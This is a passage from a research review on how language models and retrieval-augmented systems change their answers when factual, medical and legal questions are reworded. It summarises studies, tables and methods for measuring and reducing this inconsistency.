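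Fine-tuning also adds new facts to a model, and experiments by Jang and colleagues suggest that different wordings at least partly share the storage it creates. Their statement-only model had never seen "The capital city of X is" but completed it correctly in 88.5% of cases. As stronger evidence, replacing one hidden state made the model answer correctly in the list form without any change to its parameters, so it did not need a second copy of the fact for that wording. For names, the only evidence of shared storage is the correlation, described earlier, between accuracy and a subject's total mentions.

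### Conflicting training text

Elazar and colleagues also conjecture that BERT, which learned mainly from Wikipedia, was more consistent than RoBERTa and ALBERT because the additional text those two learned from may have made them forget some facts or may have contradicted those facts. A contradiction would strengthen a competing answer and narrow the leading answer's lead, so a change of wording would be more likely to reverse the two.

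They did not test this, and their experiment with smaller training sets is only loosely relevant. They compared versions of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on samples of Wikipedia and books:

| Training text | Accuracy | Pairwise consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 11.2% | 37.1% |
| 10 million tokens | 17.3% | 29.8% |
| 100 million tokens | 22.1% | 31.5% |
| 1 billion tokens | 38.0% | 50.6% |
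| Full RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 52.1% |

The full model was trained on much more text, most of it from other sources, but was hardly better than the version trained on a billion tokens. This could be because the extra text contradicted some of the facts or because it rarely mentioned them. Consistency also did not rise steadily with the amount of training text. The model trained on the least text was more consistent than the next two, perhaps because it had far fewer parameters or because it had learned so few facts that it kept giving the same common answers.

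Researchers could test this properly with the invented biographies by giving some of the invented people two different birthplaces in the training text, varying how often each one appears, and measuring how often the model's answer changes when they reword the question.

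## Reworded questions when the model looks up documents

The explanations so far concern models that answer from memory. Many current systems first search a collection of documents and then answer from what they find, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. A model with the right passage in front of it no longer has to recall the fact, so one would expect the wording of the question to matter less. The process has three steps:

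1. A program called the retriever converts the question into a vector. It has already done the same for every passage in the collection.
2. The retriever ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to the question's and selects the top few.
3. A language model, the reader, receives the question together with these passages and writes the answer.

Rewording a question can affect both which passages are retrieved and how the model answers from them. "Anne Redpath passed away in" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in" have slightly different vectors, so the retriever may rank different passages highest. The model that reads the passages also takes the question as input, so it may answer the two wordings differently even when the passages are identical.

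### The Atlas experiments

Hagström and colleagues separated these two effects with Atlas, a model built to answer from retrieved passages. They tested it on ParaRel\*, with 20 passages per query from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, which dates from about the same time as the facts.

| System | Pairwise consistency | Accuracy | Accuracy on all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas-base | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
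| Atlas-large | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Atlas-base without passages | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| T5-base, the model that Atlas-base started from | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Atlas-base was slightly more consistent than LLaMA-65B (0.71), which has about 200 times as many parameters. Comparing Atlas with and without passages is a little unfair, because nobody had adapted it to work without them. But T5-base and BERT-large, which never use passages, scored about the same as Atlas without them, so the passages probably account for most of the gain in consistency.

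Retrieval nearly doubled accuracy, but answers were still often inconsistent. Atlas-base failed on at least one rewording for almost half of the facts it got right with the original template.

Some of this inconsistency could come from the retriever. On average, two wordings of a question shared about half of their passages (0.51), while questions about different subjects shared almost none. The true agreement between passages is probably higher, since two different passages can state the same fact. However, passage overlap correlated only weakly with agreement between answers (0.16), accounting for less than 3% of the variance. The average overlap was 0.53 when two wordings received the same answer and 0.45 when they didn't.

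To test the effect directly, Hagström and colleagues gave every wording of a question the same passages. One of their examples asks where Eibenstock, a German town, is located:

| Passages | Pairwise consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each wording fetches its own | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| All wordings get those fetched for one of them | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All wordings get those fetched for another place, Glencree | 0.61 | 0.42 |
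| All wordings get the same random passages | 0.58 | 0.42 |

When the reader model received the same relevant passages for every wording, disagreement fell only from 0.26 to 0.21, so about four fifths of it remained. The awkward templates in ParaRel\* explain part of what remained. With normal retrieval, Atlas-base had a consistency of 0.83 when both templates were natural and 0.68 when one was not.

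The irrelevant passages were also the same for every wording of a question, but with them Atlas was about as inconsistent and inaccurate as it was with no passages. Retrieval therefore helps because of what the passages contain, and keeping them the same across wordings does little by itself.

Atlas seems to change its answer more often when the retrieved passages give that answer less support. Hagström and colleagues ranked the permitted answers by how often each appeared in the passages, from 0 for the most frequent to 1 for the least. Atlas-base's answers had an average rank of 0.06 when two wordings of a question got the same answer and 0.19 when they got different ones. This rank had a correlation of −0.34 with consistency, about twice as strong as that of passage overlap. The same pattern could also arise if some questions are hard for both the retriever and the reader.

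### The same comparison with newer models

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* repeats the comparison with models that write their own answers. It measures end-to-end consistency, with passages retrieved separately for each paraphrase, and generator consistency, with the original question's passages used for every paraphrase. LLaMA-3.1-8B answered five paraphrases of each question from five Wikipedia passages, using greedy decoding, and a judge model determined which answers agreed. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how much of the disagreement disappeared when all paraphrases had the same passages.

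| Dataset | End-to-end consistency | Generator consistency | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 77.8% | 88.5% | 48% |
| HotpotQA (short answers) | 62.5% | 71.9% | 25% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (several steps) | 65.5% | 76.4% | 32% |
| MuSiQue (several steps) | 48.2% | 69.7% | 42% |
| ELI5 (long answers) | 62.8% | 74.2% | 31% |
| Natural Questions (long answers) | 53.2% | 68.2% | 32% |

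The passages matter more here than they did for Atlas, where holding them fixed removed about 19% of the disagreement, but at least half of the disagreement remains on every dataset. Some of it will be judging error, because the judge's short prompts allow mistakes.

The two studies probably found similar overlap, although their figures look different. The Con-RAG study reports Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared passages divided by the number of distinct passages across the two lists. If two lists of five share three passages, they contain seven distinct ones, so the score is 3/7, or 0.43, although 60% of each list is shared. The 32.5% reported for TriviaQA therefore means that about half of each list was shared, much as with Atlas.

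On Natural Questions, holding the passages fixed helped more when the retrieved passages overlapped less. It raised consistency from 41.5% to 67.0% when the Jaccard score was below 0.2, but only from 64.9% to 69.2% when the score was at least 0.5. Generator consistency was almost the same in both groups, so the questions with low overlap were not simply harder for the generator. Atlas may have shown a weaker relationship because it received 20 passages instead of five, which makes both lists more likely to contain the fact.

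Average accuracy, by contrast, hardly changed, which was also true of the chat models that answer from memory. On TriviaQA, 74.0% of replies to the original questions contained the correct answer, compared with 73.3% of replies to the paraphrases. The figures for HotpotQA were 42.0% and 42.4%. The largest drop on any of the short-answer datasets was 4.3 points.

The way the researchers wrote the paraphrases also helped to keep accuracy stable. For short answers, the model that wrote them could see the correct answer and had to keep it the same. When it couldn't see the answer, it turned a question about someone's nationality into one about their ethnic background. Exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 37.0% to 27.4% with paraphrases written this way, but only to 36.4% with those written with the answer in view. The researchers plausibly attribute the larger drop to changes in meaning.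 But a model that sees the answer may also avoid faithful wordings that would make the question harder, and real users don't know the answer when they choose their wording.

### Training the reader to agree with itself

The study's training method, Con-RAG, uses reinforcement learning to reward the reader for giving similar answers to different paraphrases. Each training question has six paraphrases, which fetch their own passages, and the reader samples four answers to each. If there are n paraphrases with g answers each, the reward for answer j to paraphrase i is its average similarity to all the answers given to the other paraphrases:

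r(i, j) = 1/[(n − 1)g] · ∑ sim(o(i, j), o(u, m)), over all u ≠ i and all m,

where o(i, j) is the answer itself. With six paraphrases and four answers, each answer has 20 others to match. If 15 of them are "Edinburgh" and five are "London", then "Edinburgh" earns 0.75 and "London" earns 0.25. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for the same paraphrase, and less likely if it is below. To save computation, the researchers compare each answer with only three others, chosen at random. They measure similarity with BLEU, the word-overlap score.

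This reward doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so if most of them were wrongly "London", training would reinforce the error. For short answers, the researchers therefore add a second reward for overlap with the correct answer. For long answers, they use only the similarity reward, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The table shows LLaMA-3.1-8B before and after training. For the first four datasets, accuracy is the share of replies that contain the correct answer. For the last two, it is based on a judge's verdict.

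| Dataset | End-to-end consistency | Generator consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% → 91.3% | 88.5% → 93.0% | 74% → 83% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5% → 73.6% | 71.9% → 88.2% | 42% → 48% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5% → 77.8% | 76.4% → 95.5% | 37% → 40% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% → 72.3% | 69.7% → 92.7% | 12% → 25% |
| ELI5 | 62.8% → 72.7% | 74.2% → 80.8% | 74% → 78% |
| Natural Questions | 53.2% → 59.3% | 68.2% → 75.5% | 61% → 59% |

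Consistency rose on every dataset. The smaller changes in accuracy may be due to chance, since most of the accuracies are whole percentages, which would fit a test of only about 100 questions per dataset.

An experiment with the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA tested the two rewards separately and together. The similarity reward alone raised end-to-end consistency from 73.0% to 79.0% but barely changed accuracy (58.0% to 59.0%). The accuracy reward alone gave 75.0% consistency and 60.4% accuracy, and both together gave 81.8% and 68.0%. So most of the accuracy gain on short answers required training with the correct answers as well as the similarity reward.

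Con-RAG trains only the reader, so differences between the passages cause a larger share of the disagreement that remains. After training, 22.2% of pairs still disagreed on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 4.5% did when the passages were the same. Training the reader further on fixed passages could do little about the disagreement caused by differing passages. The researchers argue that a reader should learn to handle varying passages anyway, because developers often rely on outside search services they cannot retrain.

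They also argue that consistent wrong answers are better than inconsistent wrong ones because they are more predictable. This is debatable, since a user who gets two different answers has more reason to check them than a user who gets the same wrong answer twice. The researchers acknowledge that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative.

### More natural rewordings

Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (*Out of Style*, 2025) tested two retrievers and nine language models on questions rewritten to be less formal, more polite or harder to read, or to contain errors. For example, "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" On the PopQA dataset, these changes reduced accuracy by an average of 22.5% with retrieval and 10.8% without it. These drops are relative to accuracy on the original questions, so the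 larger drop doesn't mean that the systems with retrieval ended up less accurate.

Some of these rewrites are not paraphrases. Translating questions into Afrikaans and back did the most damage, and in one case it changed the name of a ship from HMS Blankney to "HMS Blankey". Translation reduced the share of the top five passages that contained the answer by 19.6% on average, compared with 6.5% for making the questions more polite.

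The measured effect of rewording also depends on how replies are scored. On MS MARCO, a set of questions from Bing users, Qwen2.5-72B appeared to lose 20.7% of its accuracy with informal wording when a program looked for the exact answer in the reply, but only 4.1% when a model judged the replies. On PopQA, where answers are mostly names, the two methods gave similar losses of 10.7% and 11.8%.

Some systems let the model decide whether to search, and rewording a question can change that decision. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, asked people to rewrite 600 questions twice each. In up to 55% of cases, depending on the dataset, at least one rewrite changed whether a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model searched. In a test with QwQ-32B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy was 59.2% for the original questions and 43.4% for the human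 rewrites.

This drop is far larger than the one in the Con-RAG study. The human rewrites were shorter and often left out clues, and some may have changed the question. For example, one original question asks which of two films has the director who was born earlier, so the expected answer is a film. Its rewrite begins "Who was born first director of", which seems to ask for a person.

Evidence on current assistants with built-in web search comes from product recommendations. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on requests such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (software for managing customer relations). The recommended brands had a Jaccard overlap of 0.50 to 0.61 when the researchers repeated a prompt, and 0.29 when they reworded it. Raising the models' reasoning effort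 made almost no difference.

These requests have no single correct answer, so the rates don't carry over to factual questions. The researchers, who work at a company called Unusual, also used different prompts for the repeats and the rewordings. But even identical prompts led to different sources. The overlap between the websites consulted was 0.40 to 0.74, so tests of assistants that search the web need repeats as a control too. There seem to be no comparable measurements for factual questions.

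### Rewriting the query

A possible remedy is to rewrite the question before the search. If a program turned every paraphrase into the same standard query, the retriever would return the same passages each time. However, the program is usually a language model, so its output may also depend on the wording. The model may also change the question's meaning, and if it makes the same mistake for every paraphrase, the system will give the same wrong answer to all of them.

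Cao and colleagues tested a related method called HyDE, in which a model writes an imaginary passage answering the question and the retriever searches for real passages similar to it. On PopQA with one of their retrievers, HyDE improved retrieval by an average of 2.6% for most kinds of reworded question. But it worsened retrieval by 11% for the translated questions and 5.4% for the originals.

Reranking worked better. A second model reads the question alongside each retrieved passage and reorders the passages. This improved retrieval by 16.6% for reworded questions and 7.4% for the originals, and answers by 8.5% and 1.8% respectively. Reranking probably helps because rewording often pushes the right passage down the list without removing it. With one retriever, typing errors reduced the share of passages containing the answer by 22% among the top five, but only 12% among the top 100. Neither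 test measured whether answers to different wordings agreed.

Systems that search several times write a new query at each step, so an early difference between queries can grow. In the example about the two films, the first two searches were almost the same for both wordings. By the fourth, the system was looking for a Korean director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, which is an Ethiopian film. Across the human rewrites, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues found that the more the queries differed from those for the original question, the more often the search missed the necessary documents (a correlation of magnitude 0.35). They describe this as a causal chain but did not test it by replacing the altered queries with the original ones.

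*RE-Searcher* (2025) proposes having the model state a goal before each search and then check whether the results meet it. It reports better accuracy and more resistance to misleading results. This check could catch a query that strays from the question, provided the stated goal accurately reflects the question.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

A developer whose system gives inconsistent answers can find out where the problem lies by running the same questions under several conditions:

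1. **Repeats:** ask the original question several times with search on, as a control.
2. **Normal system:** let each wording fetch its own passages.
3. **Fixed passages:** give every wording the passages fetched for the original question.
4. **Fixed wording:** ask the original question each time, but with the passages that each paraphrase fetched.
5. **No passages:** ask every wording with search off.

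Neither the Atlas nor the Con-RAG experiments included the fourth condition, but without it a developer could underestimate the effect of the passages. Suppose that answers disagree in 30% of pairs normally, 18% with fixed passages and 20% with fixed wording. The last two figures add up to more than 30% because, for some questions, either cause is enough to change the answer. Fixing the passages removes 12 points of disagreement, but different passages alone can produce 20. The passages therefore account for between 12 and 20 of the 30 points, and a developer who ran only the third condition would see only the 12.

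Comparing a model's answers with and without retrieved passages shows whether retrieval makes them more consistent overall. For Atlas, disagreement was 0.40 without passages and 0.26 with them, so retrieval removed more inconsistency than it introduced. If disagreement is lower without passages, the search is probably adding conflicting or distracting text. The comparison is less reliable for a model trained to always use passages.

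It also helps to check whether the fixed passages contain the answer. If they don't, the reader has to rely on what it learned in training, and its inconsistent answers are a poor measure of how it handles good evidence. If the passages do contain the answer and the reader's answers still vary, the developer should work on the reader, for example with training like Con-RAG's. If the disagreement disappears with fixed passages, reranking or a better retriever is the more promising fix.

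Some assistants don't let the tester control which passages their search returns. The tester can instead turn the search off and paste the same passages into each prompt, although the assistant may treat pasted text differently from its own search results.

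## Medical and legal questions

A changed answer matters more when someone is likely to act on it, as with questions about an illness or an insurance claim. But studies of such questions often change more than the wording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) groups spelling errors, synonyms, reordered sentences and misleading cues together as prompt variations. One of its example synonyms replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the chest, with "stethoscope", the instrument. A model that answers the two versions differently may be responding to a different question.

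### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example | What a correct system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pure paraphrase | "Does X work for Y?" and "Is X effective against Y?" | Give the same answer |
| Lay instead of technical vocabulary | "Dyspnea" and "shortness of breath" | Give the same answer, perhaps in simpler words |
| Leading or negative framing | "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" | Describe the evidence in the same way, even if "yes" becomes "no" |
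| Added or missing facts | A severe headache, and a severe headache that began suddenly | Change the answer if the fact matters, and ask about it if it is missing |

Only pure paraphrase and lay vocabulary can be assumed to leave a factual answer unchanged, and a lay term must be as specific as the technical term it replaces. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in their framing study *This Treatment Works, Right?*, simplified a question about "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma" to one about "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer". Uterine carcinosarcoma is a rare form of womb cancer, so the simplified question could have a different correct answer.

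It is harder to judge whether a change in framing should change the answer, because a leading question often contains a claim. If a user writes that their doctor says a treatment won't work, the doctor may have information about the patient that the system lacks. The system could reasonably suggest asking the doctor why, but its account of the trial results should stay the same.

In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. They told the models that other physicians had ruled out an answer that was in fact correct. This caused more errors than saying the physicians thought the answer "might not be" right. GPT-4o was the most easily misled. The models should have disagreed with the physicians,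 because the details of the case supported the rejected answer.

Lim and colleagues also removed facts from the questions. On MedQA, accuracy fell most when they left out the physical exam findings or the test results. This drop doesn't show inconsistency, because a doctor with less information would also do worse. The system could ask for the missing result in a conversation, but not in a multiple-choice exam.

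### Leading questions with the same evidence

Yun and colleagues tested how a question's framing affects the answer when the evidence stays the same. They built 6,614 pairs of questions from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the clinical trials of a treatment. Each pair had a positive and a negative version, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Every prompt included the abstracts of the trials in the review, so differences in retrieval could not affect the answers.

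The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled each reply by its conclusion: the treatment raised the medical outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or the evidence was uncertain. Two replies counted as agreeing if they received the same label.

On average, replies to the positive and negative versions agreed in 72.0% of pairs. When the researchers asked the positive question twice in identical words, the replies agreed in only 76.2% of cases, so most of the disagreement would have occurred without any change of framing.

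The remaining difference of 4.2 percentage points is too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but it may not all come from the framing. The study had no neutral rewording, such as "Is X effective against Y?", so some of the difference could come from any change in wording. The study also repeated only the positive questions. If replies to the same negative question vary more, negative framing may make the conclusion less predictable without pushing it in either direction.

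The gap was larger in four-turn conversations, in which the user asked about the treatment, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, and finally announced a decision. Agreement was 78.4% for repeated conversations and 70.7% between positive and negative ones. These conversations add claims as well as changing the framing, so the 7.7-point gap reflects both.

Plain language made no detectable difference to the framing effect. Agreement fell from 76.1% to 71.5% for technical questions and from 75.5% to 71.9% for plain ones. The study compared positive with negative questions within each style, not technical questions with their plain versions, so it doesn't show whether patients and doctors would get the same answers.

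Measures of textual similarity barely detected the effect. The average cosine similarity between replies was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for differently framed questions than for repeats of the same question, so a test of medical advice needs to compare the conclusions directly.

### Cases in the patient's own words

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, studied whole cases instead of single questions. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices. The clinical voice resembled a doctor's notes, the socioeconomic voice emphasized money and work, and the cultural voice drew on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Another model checked that each retelling contained every original fact. Three physicians then read 300 of the retellings and found no fact missing or altered.

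Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered the exam question after each version, using greedy decoding.

| | Clinical | Socioeconomic | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 63.5% | 54.6% | 53.1% |
| Average length in words | 117 | 261 | 301 |
| Gives the age as a number | 99.9% | 50.7% | 52.1% |
| Adds a clinically relevant detail (range across three judges) | 23–61% | 86–94% | 79–91% |

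All 12 models scored lower on both patient-voice versions, by 9.6 points on average. In the clinical version of one frontotemporal dementia case, the patient had no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease. In the cultural version, the patient said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

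The last three rows of the table show why these retellings are not pure paraphrases. The checks would catch missing facts but allowed new ones, such as a home remedy or an exposure to something harmful. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on smaller sets of cases. The gap was still 9.4 points when neither patient version added more than one relevant detail. It was 6.5 points (95% interval 2.6 to 10.5) when both versions also gave the age as a number, but only 106 cases met these conditions.

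The clinical versions were also generated at a lower temperature (0.25, compared with 0.90), which makes output less random and may have made them clearer. Singh and colleagues therefore describe the result as sensitivity to these retellings, not as proof that the patient's way of speaking is the cause. The evidence suggests that models lose accuracy when patients tell their own stories, and that the added details cannot explain all of the loss.

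Changing only the vocabulary seems to matter less. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, asked several small models 200 MedQA questions and 200 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, each in both a formal clinical style and plain everyday language. On both sets, the accuracy of each of the four instruction-tuned models differed by no more than 2 points between the two styles. On PubMedQA, where the prompt includes a research abstract, three of the four did better with plain language, one of them by 13.5 points. These averages could hide many changes to individual answers.

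Singh and colleagues also tried several ways to narrow the gap between the clinical and patient voices. Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke removed 14% of the gap, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised this to 22%. A better method was to have the same model rewrite the patient's story as a clinical case and then answer from the rewrite. This cut the gap from 9.8 to 4.7 points in the 11 models that could do it, and raised accuracy on the patient voices by 3.9 points. Extracting the facts into a fixed form narrowed the gap about as much, but overall accuracy was 7.1 points lower than with rewriting. However, the rewrites sometimes contained invented details, which would be a serious fault in a real consultation.

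### Stable answers that are wrong

In Hariprasad's study, the most consistent model was also the least accurate of the four instruction-tuned ones. Each question appeared in five styles: original, formal, plain, direct, and a role-play in which the model was told to answer as a physician. The consistency score is the share of styles that received the most common answer. The table gives the results for MedQA, where every question has four options.

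| Model | Consistency | Accuracy of the majority answer | Same answer in all five styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.888 | 40.0% | 63.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.800 | 45.0% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.776 | 49.0% | 35.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 0.698 | 48.0% | 19.5% |

Gemma 2 gave the same answer in all five styles on 127 of the 200 questions, but that answer was wrong on 77 of them. It was therefore right on at most 50 of the 127, or 39%, no better than its accuracy on the whole set. If a clinician had rephrased a question to check Gemma 2's answer, getting the same answer again would not have been evidence that it was correct.

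Most differences in accuracy between the models on MedQA were not significant, so their exact ranking is uncertain. The role-play prompts also do more than paraphrase the questions. They lowered Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on MedQA to 26.5%, compared with 48.0% in the direct style. Hariprasad concludes that role-play reduced accuracy for every model and dataset, but in the study's own results, Llama 3.2 scored 65.0% on PubMedQA with role-play, its best result in any style.

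Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, found the opposite problem in pathology, where paraphrasing changed individual answers without detectably changing average accuracy. They gave four systems multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tissue and reworded the questions while keeping the slide, the options and the correct answer fixed. Between 8% and 23% of the answers changed, depending on the system, but gains and losses largely cancelled, as with the chat models on general questions. The paper doesn't report how often answers changed when the same wording was repeated, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

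SlideChat, the most stable of the four systems, is another example of how answers can be stable for a bad reason. In a separate test, it answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. The language model it was built from scored only 43.5% without the slide, so SlideChat had evidently learned which answers were common in this kind of test. Answers that hardly depend on the slide give no assurance about a patient's tissue, however stable they are.

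### What the trial with the public tested

The best-known evidence on medical chatbots comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, received medical scenarios written by doctors and had to name the likely conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

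Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. They chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to a model, but the participants wrote their own messages. These messages differed in vocabulary, framing and content at once, so the trial did not isolate the effect of wording. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. These failures have more to do with missing information than with paraphrase.

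In the trial's most quoted example, two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. A *New York Times* article, reprinted by CNA as *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, presents the pair as evidence that slight variations in wording changed the advice. But Bean and colleagues note that only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic sign of such a bleed, so the second message contained an important additional fact.

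GPT-4o's reply to the first participant was still unsafe. The participant described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis, and the model advised rest at home without knowing how the headache began. It should have asked about this or told the participant to get urgent help. The reply would have been wrong even if nobody had sent the second message.

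Bean and colleagues also ran the trial with simulated patients played by GPT-4o instead of human participants, ten times for each combination of scenario and model. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. Real participants varied much more. Tests that use paraphrased questions written by one model may therefore underestimate how often answers differ between real users.

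### Settled law and contested law

Some legal questions have a settled answer. The US Constitution requires senators to be at least 30 years old, and a system should give that age however the question is worded. Other questions depend on interpretation, as in the US case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, where the parties disputed whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy.

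*Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that a question open to several legal approaches may have more than one viable answer. A correct system should then explain, however the question is worded, that the point is disputed and what the main arguments are. If it tells one user that the trampoline is covered and another that it isn't, neither answer is necessarily wrong, but both users may think the law is clearer than it is.

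*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) deliberately uses contested questions, taken from 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model summarised the facts and each side's arguments and changed the names. Other models were then asked which party should win. Each model received exactly the same text 20 times at temperature zero, so the study measures chance variation, not the effect of paraphrasing.

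| Model | Questions on which both parties won at least once | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

These rates are higher than a comparison of two answers would give, because a question counts as unstable if even one of 20 runs gives a different verdict. If 19 runs favor one party and one favors the other, only 10% of pairs of runs disagree. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini had similarly lopsided splits.

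A legal expert read pairs of replies in which the same model gave opposite verdicts, and found no unsound analysis. The replies differed in how much weight they gave each argument. This supports treating the changes as instability on hard questions rather than errors about the law. The three models in the table date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, did change the question. They gave 14 open-weight models and GPT-4 nine versions of the question for each of 138 insurance disputes like the trampoline case, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply. Small changes in format could lead to very different conclusions. The models' judgements were also at best moderately correlated with those of 1,338 people who considered the same disputes.

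Only some of the nine versions are simple paraphrases. Asking for "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or reversing the order of the two options, does not change the question's meaning. Other versions add negation, such as asking whether the model agrees with the statement that John is not covered. This reverses the correct answer, and a bare "no" to "is John not covered?" is ambiguous even between people. A changed conclusion may therefore reflect difficulty with negation more than an inconsistent interpretation of the policy. The people could also answer "can't decide", but the models' questions did not include that option.

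Purushothama and colleagues describe an earlier study by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi (not the Choi who wrote *RoParQ*) that comes closer to testing paraphrase alone. He generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found that answers were considerably sensitive to wording across models and training methods. So many paraphrases give a reliable measure of how much the answers to each scenario vary, but five scenarios can't show how common this sensitivity is across legal disputes. The 138 disputes are more useful for that.

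The worst-case rate may be the relevant one for contested questions. The federal judge Kevin Newsom has reported in his opinions how chatbots explained "landscaping" and "physically restrained". If courts gave such answers weight, each side would have a reason to try many wordings and present the one that favoured it. None of these legal studies measures how often rewording changes the answer to a settled question, so the rates for general factual questions are the nearest guide.

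### What a flip rate means for 10,000 questions

Suppose a health service answers 10,000 questions, and 10% of its answers would change if the question were reworded. About 1,000 people would then have received an answer that depended on their wording, and most of them would not know this because they asked only once.

If gains and losses cancel, as they largely did for the chat models, rewording changes which people receive wrong answers but not how many do, so it doesn't necessarily create 1,000 extra errors.

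Many changed answers would also make no difference to what the person should do. A system that suggests a cold under one wording and hay fever under another may recommend self-care both times. If it switches between meningitis and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, the advice should be to go to hospital either way. Let N be the number of questions, f the flip rate and s the share of flips that change the advised action. The number of people whose advice depends on the wording is then

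N × f × s.

| Service | Flip rate | Share of flips that change the action | People affected out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 50 |
| B | 4% | 50% | 200 |

Service B has the lower flip rate, but its advice depends on the wording for four times as many people. The direction of the change also matters. Sending someone to hospital unnecessarily wastes time and money, but telling someone with a brain haemorrhage to rest at home could kill them. In law, different reasoning behind the same advice may be harmless, but a different filing deadline could make someone lose their claim.

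The published studies rarely report s. Yun and colleagues come fairly close by comparing replies' conclusions about the trials, but they count a change from "higher" to "uncertain" the same as one from "higher" to "lower". At their average rates, reframing 10,000 questions would change about 2,800 conclusions, while merely repeating the questions would change about 2,380. Removing the effect of framing but leaving the chance variation would therefore prevent only about 420 of the changes.

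Yun and colleagues also cite Gourabathina and colleagues (2025), who studied treatment recommendations. Changes in tone, sentence structure and demographic details shifted the recommendations by 7–9% on average. This figure combines the effects of rewording with the effects of changing who the patient is.

Measuring s well takes a large test. With a flip rate of 10%, a test of 500 questions would produce only about 50 flips. If none of them changed the advised action, s could still be as high as 6% at 95% confidence. At that value, flips would change the advised action for 60 people in 10,000. A developer could get a better estimate by adding questions about emergencies and asking for a course of action under every wording. The trial's five-point scale, from self-care to ambulance, would make the changes easy to count.

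Zhang and colleagues want evaluations of pathology systems to report how many answers change under paraphrase and reframing. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers, policymakers and regulators consider testing language models with real users before the models reach patients. Such trials measure whether people end up with the right advice, but a controlled paraphrase test can show whether the wording caused an error.

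## Detecting and reducing wording-dependent answers

Inconsistent answers across paraphrases can indicate an error even when the correct answer is unknown. Developers can flag these answers as doubtful, combine the answers to several wordings, or train the model to depend less on wording.

### Disagreement as a warning of error

Semantic entropy, the measure from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, requires only one wording of the question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to find confabulations, which are wrong, arbitrary answers that tend to change each time the model is asked. The detector samples several answers to the question, groups them by meaning, and flags the answer if the entropy of the groups is above a chosen threshold.

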